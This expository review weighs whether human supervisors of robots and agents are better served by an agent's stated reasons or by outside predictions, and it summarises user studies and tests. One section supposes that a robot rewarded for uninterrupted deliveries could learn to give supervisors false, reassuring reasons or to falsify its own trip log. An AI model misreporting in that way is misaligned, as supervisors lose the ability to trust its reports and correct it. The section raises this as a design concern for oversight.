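Predictions are well suited to an agent's next few steps. *PAN* (2025), which introduces a world model of the same name, tested several models on sequences of up to nine actions, and all of them became less consistent as the sequences grew. Cosmos-2 had the best score after one action, 93.0, but PAN had overtaken it by the fifth, and Cosmos-2 ended at 63.9. Developers can slow this decline in several ways, but according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), none eliminates it.

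For a whole task, the agent's goal and a broad plan are usually a better choice than a detailed forecast. A detailed plan is no more reliable, because the language models above rarely kept to their longer plans. If the user is watching throughout, a predictor can also restart from the agent's actual position every few seconds, which stops its errors from building up. All this evidence comes from tests without human participants.

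### How fast must the user react?

A pedestrian with two seconds to decide can use an arrow but probably not a written explanation. In *Less or More* (2025), a user study of recommendations on very small devices, people who saw explanations understood the recommendations better but took longer to choose. Structured explanations added less than half the delay of unstructured ones.

*Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) tested signals asking people to take control of an automated car. People reacted faster to a plain signal than to signals that also carried instructions or information. But the plain signal did not clearly reduce the overall time people took to take control, and they may have reacted faster to it only because it was familiar. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure made people worse at judging when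 to follow an AI's advice and lowered their accuracy.

These studies don't compare a forecast with a reason, so they mainly show that extra meaning takes time to process. But a reason can be as short as "Wet floor," which people can read almost as fast as an arrow. When people have only seconds to react, a designer can show a short cue first and give the full reason afterwards.

### Could the agent gain by misreporting?

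Suppose the robot's training rewarded deliveries that no supervisor interrupted. The robot would then earn more reward by giving supervisors reassuring reasons, whether or not they were true, so training could favour such reasons without anyone intending it. Training a predictor only to match the robot's behaviour would create no such incentive.

This argument favours an outside prediction only if the agent doesn't control the data. If the robot writes its own trip log, a false entry will mislead the predictor too. The predictor also can't learn about misconduct missing from the records. This step rests on reasoning, though one user study makes the problem look more serious. The 29 participants in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts, so designers shouldn't count on users to catch a false account.

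| Question | Favours an explanation or stated plan | Favours a prediction | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the user need? | A reason, to repair, approve or overrule | A forecast, to time or place her own actions | User studies of each separately; reasoning for the choice |
| Is there a readable plan that the agent follows? | Yes, or software enforces it | No, or the agent often departs from it | Tests without people |
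| Are there enough records or a good simulator? | No | Yes, and they cover the situations that matter | One main user study; tests without people |
| How far ahead? | The whole task, in outline | The next few steps | Tests without people |
| How fast must she react? | She has time to read | Within seconds | User studies of simpler and fuller messages |
| Could the agent gain by misreporting? | No | Yes, if the agent doesn't control the records | Reasoning |

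The answers can conflict, for example when a supervisor needs a reason from an agent that could gain by misreporting it. The first answer should then determine what information she gets, and the others should determine where it comes from. She could get a reason from a model of the agent, or get the agent's own reason along with a prediction to check it against.

### Reviewing alarms about a rare event

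Some supervisors need both a forecast and a reason. Suppose the robot makes 200 runs and 10 of them would end in harm, such as a fall down a staircase. A predictor catches 80% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

true alarms = 0.8 × 10 = 8, false alarms = 0.1 × 190 = 19

Only 8 of the 27 alarms are right, or about 30%, mostly because harmful runs are rare. If 100 of the 200 runs were harmful, the same predictor would give 80 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 89% would be right.

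Now suppose a person reviews each alarm along with a reason for it, such as "The route passes the east stairs, and the door sensor reads open." If the camera shows that the door is shut, she can let the robot continue. Say she dismisses 15 of the 19 false alarms this way, but also one of the 8 true ones.

| What the supervisor does | Harmful runs stopped | Safe runs stopped | Share of stops that were right |
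|---|---|---|---|
| Stops every flagged run | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| Reviews alarms with checkable reasons | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| Dismisses three-quarters of all alarms, true or false | 2 | 5 | 29% |

The last row shows what could happen if the reasons sounded reassuring but didn't help her tell true alarms from false ones. She would stop far fewer runs, and her stops would be no more accurate.

Using even good reasons to decide which flagged runs to stop lets one more harmful run go ahead, though it avoids 15 needless stops. If one fall does more damage than 15 needless stops, she should stop every flagged run and read the reasons afterwards. The reasons also don't help her catch the two harmful runs that the predictor missed, because she never reviews those runs.

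### A picture of what the agent expected

Four recent systems use a model of the agent or its surroundings to produce explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* starts with an agent that has learned a world model. The team trained a second model on the same experience in reverse order, so that it works out the earlier state from the later one:

forward: *P*(next state | state, action)

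reverse: *P*(state | next state, action)

When the agent does something unexpected, the user names the action she wanted. The forward model computes what that action would have led to. The reverse model then works backwards to a situation in which the agent would have taken that action, which the user sees as a picture. If the delivery robot ignored a parcel on a red shelf, the picture might show the same parcel on a blue shelf, and she could move it there.

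The team tested the pictures with 70 people and a simulated robot that made coffee from odd ingredients such as lava. In each of four scenarios, someone had removed, moved or blocked an object, and the robot failed or wasted effort. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and one group also saw what the robot had expected in each snapshot. Participants then chose which object had been affected and what had happened to it. A random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of getting both right.

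| What had changed | Correct without pictures | Correct with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 3% | 27% |
| Needed object moved | 33% | 86% |
| Needed object blocked | 27% | 62% |
| Needed object removed | 42% | 84% |
| All scenarios | 26.5% | 64.9% |

People with the pictures also reported less mental effort and took no more time. This is good evidence that such pictures help people diagnose a failure, but the conditions favoured them. The team had deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging kitchen, so the agent largely expected the original layout. A photograph of the kitchen before the change might have helped just as much, but no group saw one.

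The study did not test whether people could predict the agent's later behaviour or correct it by changing its surroundings. People with the pictures also reported more trust in the system. If they meant the robot, that is worrying, because the robot had just performed badly four times.

The reverse model learns from the same experience as the agent, so it may be unreliable in situations the agent rarely encountered, even if the picture it produces looks tidy. A developer can catch some of these errors by running the agent's policy in the pictured situation and checking whether it chooses the action the user wanted.

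### A simple model put into words

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* explains an agent's actions from its behaviour, without needing access to its network. Software fits a decision tree to what the agent does in each situation. When the user asks about an action, the software follows the tree to that action and lists the conditions along the way. A language model then writes the explanation from this list, a description of the task and a few examples.

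In the test environment, a medic and an engineer search 20 rooms for victims, some of whom are under rubble. If the engineer moves east past visible rubble and the conditions in the tree mention only unexplored rooms, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring first and will clear rubble later. Without the tree, GPT-4 assumed that the engineer wanted to clear rubble. In ambiguous situations where the agents were exploring, it identified their strategy 90% of the time with the tree's conditions and never without the tree.

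The 29 participants predicted an agent's next action significantly better with these explanations than on their first try, when they had none. The odds ratio for this improvement is 4.0 in the paper's main text but 14.15 in its appendix. For someone who is right 40% of the time without an explanation, a ratio of 4.0 would mean being right about 73% of the time with one, and a ratio of 14.15 would mean about 90%.

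Part of that improvement could come from having a second try. But people also did better with these explanations than with ones the language model wrote from raw records of the agent's moves, and a second try can't explain that difference. They didn't clearly prefer the better explanations, though. Some noticed that an explanation written from raw records didn't fit the agent's strategy and accepted it anyway, because it could have been true of a different agent.

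As with any fitted tree, the explanation will be wrong wherever the tree's choice differs from the agent's. It also covers only the current decision. When the agents were about to finish clearing rubble or rescuing someone, GPT-4 correctly predicted their next action from the explanation only 40% of the time. The method needs inputs such as room numbers and can't yet work from camera images.

### A language model that questions a simulator

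In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) let a language model run experiments before it answers a question. When a user asks, for example, "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?", the language model reads a record of the traffic and picks a query. It can remove a vehicle, add one, make one act differently, or look up what one was doing at a given time. A driving simulator reruns the scene, software turns the result into text, and the language model drafts an explanation. The model can repeat these steps up to ten times before writing the final version.

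In this example, vehicle 0 stayed in its lane when the simulator removed vehicle 1 or prevented its manoeuvre. The language model therefore had some evidence for naming vehicle 1 as the cause.

The evaluation used another language model, Claude 3.5, instead of people. The model read each explanation and chose a vehicle's goal and next action from four options each. Without an explanation, it chose the right goal 56% of the time and the right action 53% of the time.

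| Model that wrote the explanation | Goals, without simulator | Goals, with simulator | Actions, without simulator | Actions, with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 55% | 68% | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 50% | 59% | 50% |

Access to the simulator improved goal prediction for four of the five models but worsened action prediction for three. The published figures imply that each percentage is based on only about 22 answers, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the simulator, because Gyevnár and colleagues counted the best-rated draft for each question, and one of the ratings came from comparing the draft with an expert's explanation. A system in use would have no expert explanation to help it choose the best draft.

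The language model can waste its experiments. Llama sometimes removed a vehicle unrelated to its earlier queries, then based its whole explanation on that last result. Errors in the simulator are harder to spot, because the explanation will cite an incorrect test result as evidence. For example, "Vehicle 0 stayed in its lane when we removed vehicle 1" sounds just as convincing if the simulator models the cars badly.

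### Robots that explain a failure in advance

*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that gives a forecast and a reason in a single message. The robot picked up a screw and put it in a tray for a gearbox kit. The team listed the conditions each step depends on, such as having screws in the bin, and programmed the robot to check each one. If a check fails, the robot tells people which condition failed and which step it will not be able to complete.

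The 186 participants each watched three videos of failures, one with each kind of message. The simplest message was "I could not complete my task." The second came after the failure and named the step that had gone wrong, for example that the robot could not pick up the screw because it could not detect the screw. The third was the advance warning. Participants then chose the cause of the failure from a list.

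| Cause | Correct with bare notice | Correct with explanation afterwards | Correct with explanation in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Average trust was 3.66 out of 7 with the bare notice, 4.08 with the later explanation and 4.47 with the advance explanation. But the advance explanation was also more informative, because it identified the underlying condition, while the later one identified only the failed step. A robot that said "The bin is empty" after failing might have done just as well, so the study can't show how much the early timing helped people find the cause.

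Every video contained a real failure, so the study didn't test how often the checks raise false alarms. A robot at work would succeed on most attempts, so even fairly accurate checks could produce mostly false warnings, as in the staircase example. The team also wrote the checks by hand, so they can't warn of a failure nobody thought to check for, such as the robot dropping a screw because it is greasy.

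### When fluent words hide a poor model

In all four systems, the reader sees a picture or a sentence but can't see how good the model behind it is. This can leave the reader worse off than having no explanation. When Llama explained the traffic without a simulator, Claude 3.5 predicted 27% of actions correctly, about half its score with no explanation.

People are vulnerable too. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The other groups could also explore explanations of it through a dashboard, one of two chat systems with set questions, or an open-ended conversation with a language model.

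People agreed with the AI 74% of the time when they saw only its advice and 85% to 89% of the time, depending on the system, when they also had an explanation system, but their accuracy did not change significantly. The averages imply that people who saw only the advice rejected an average of about 0.9 of the AI's three wrong answers, while those who talked to the language model rejected about 0.2. The language-model group also understood least well which facts drove the AI's advice, although they spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for people without explanations.

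Conversation doesn't always have this effect. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people a deliberately weakened model that predicted bicycle rentals. Half could ask a language model questions about it, and the other half had fixed written guidance. In a later test without either aid, the two groups predicted rentals about equally well. People's predictions were off by an average of 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model.

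These participants knew from the start that the model made mistakes, and they practised on 16 cases where they saw the right answers. That may have protected them, but the study had no group without the warning and practice for comparison. A designer who adds a language model to a predictor could likewise let users practise on cases where the predictor fails. Showing the predictor's raw output beside the language model's sentence would also help, so that a user who reads "The robot will wait for you" can see that only 11 of 20 simulated runs ended that way.
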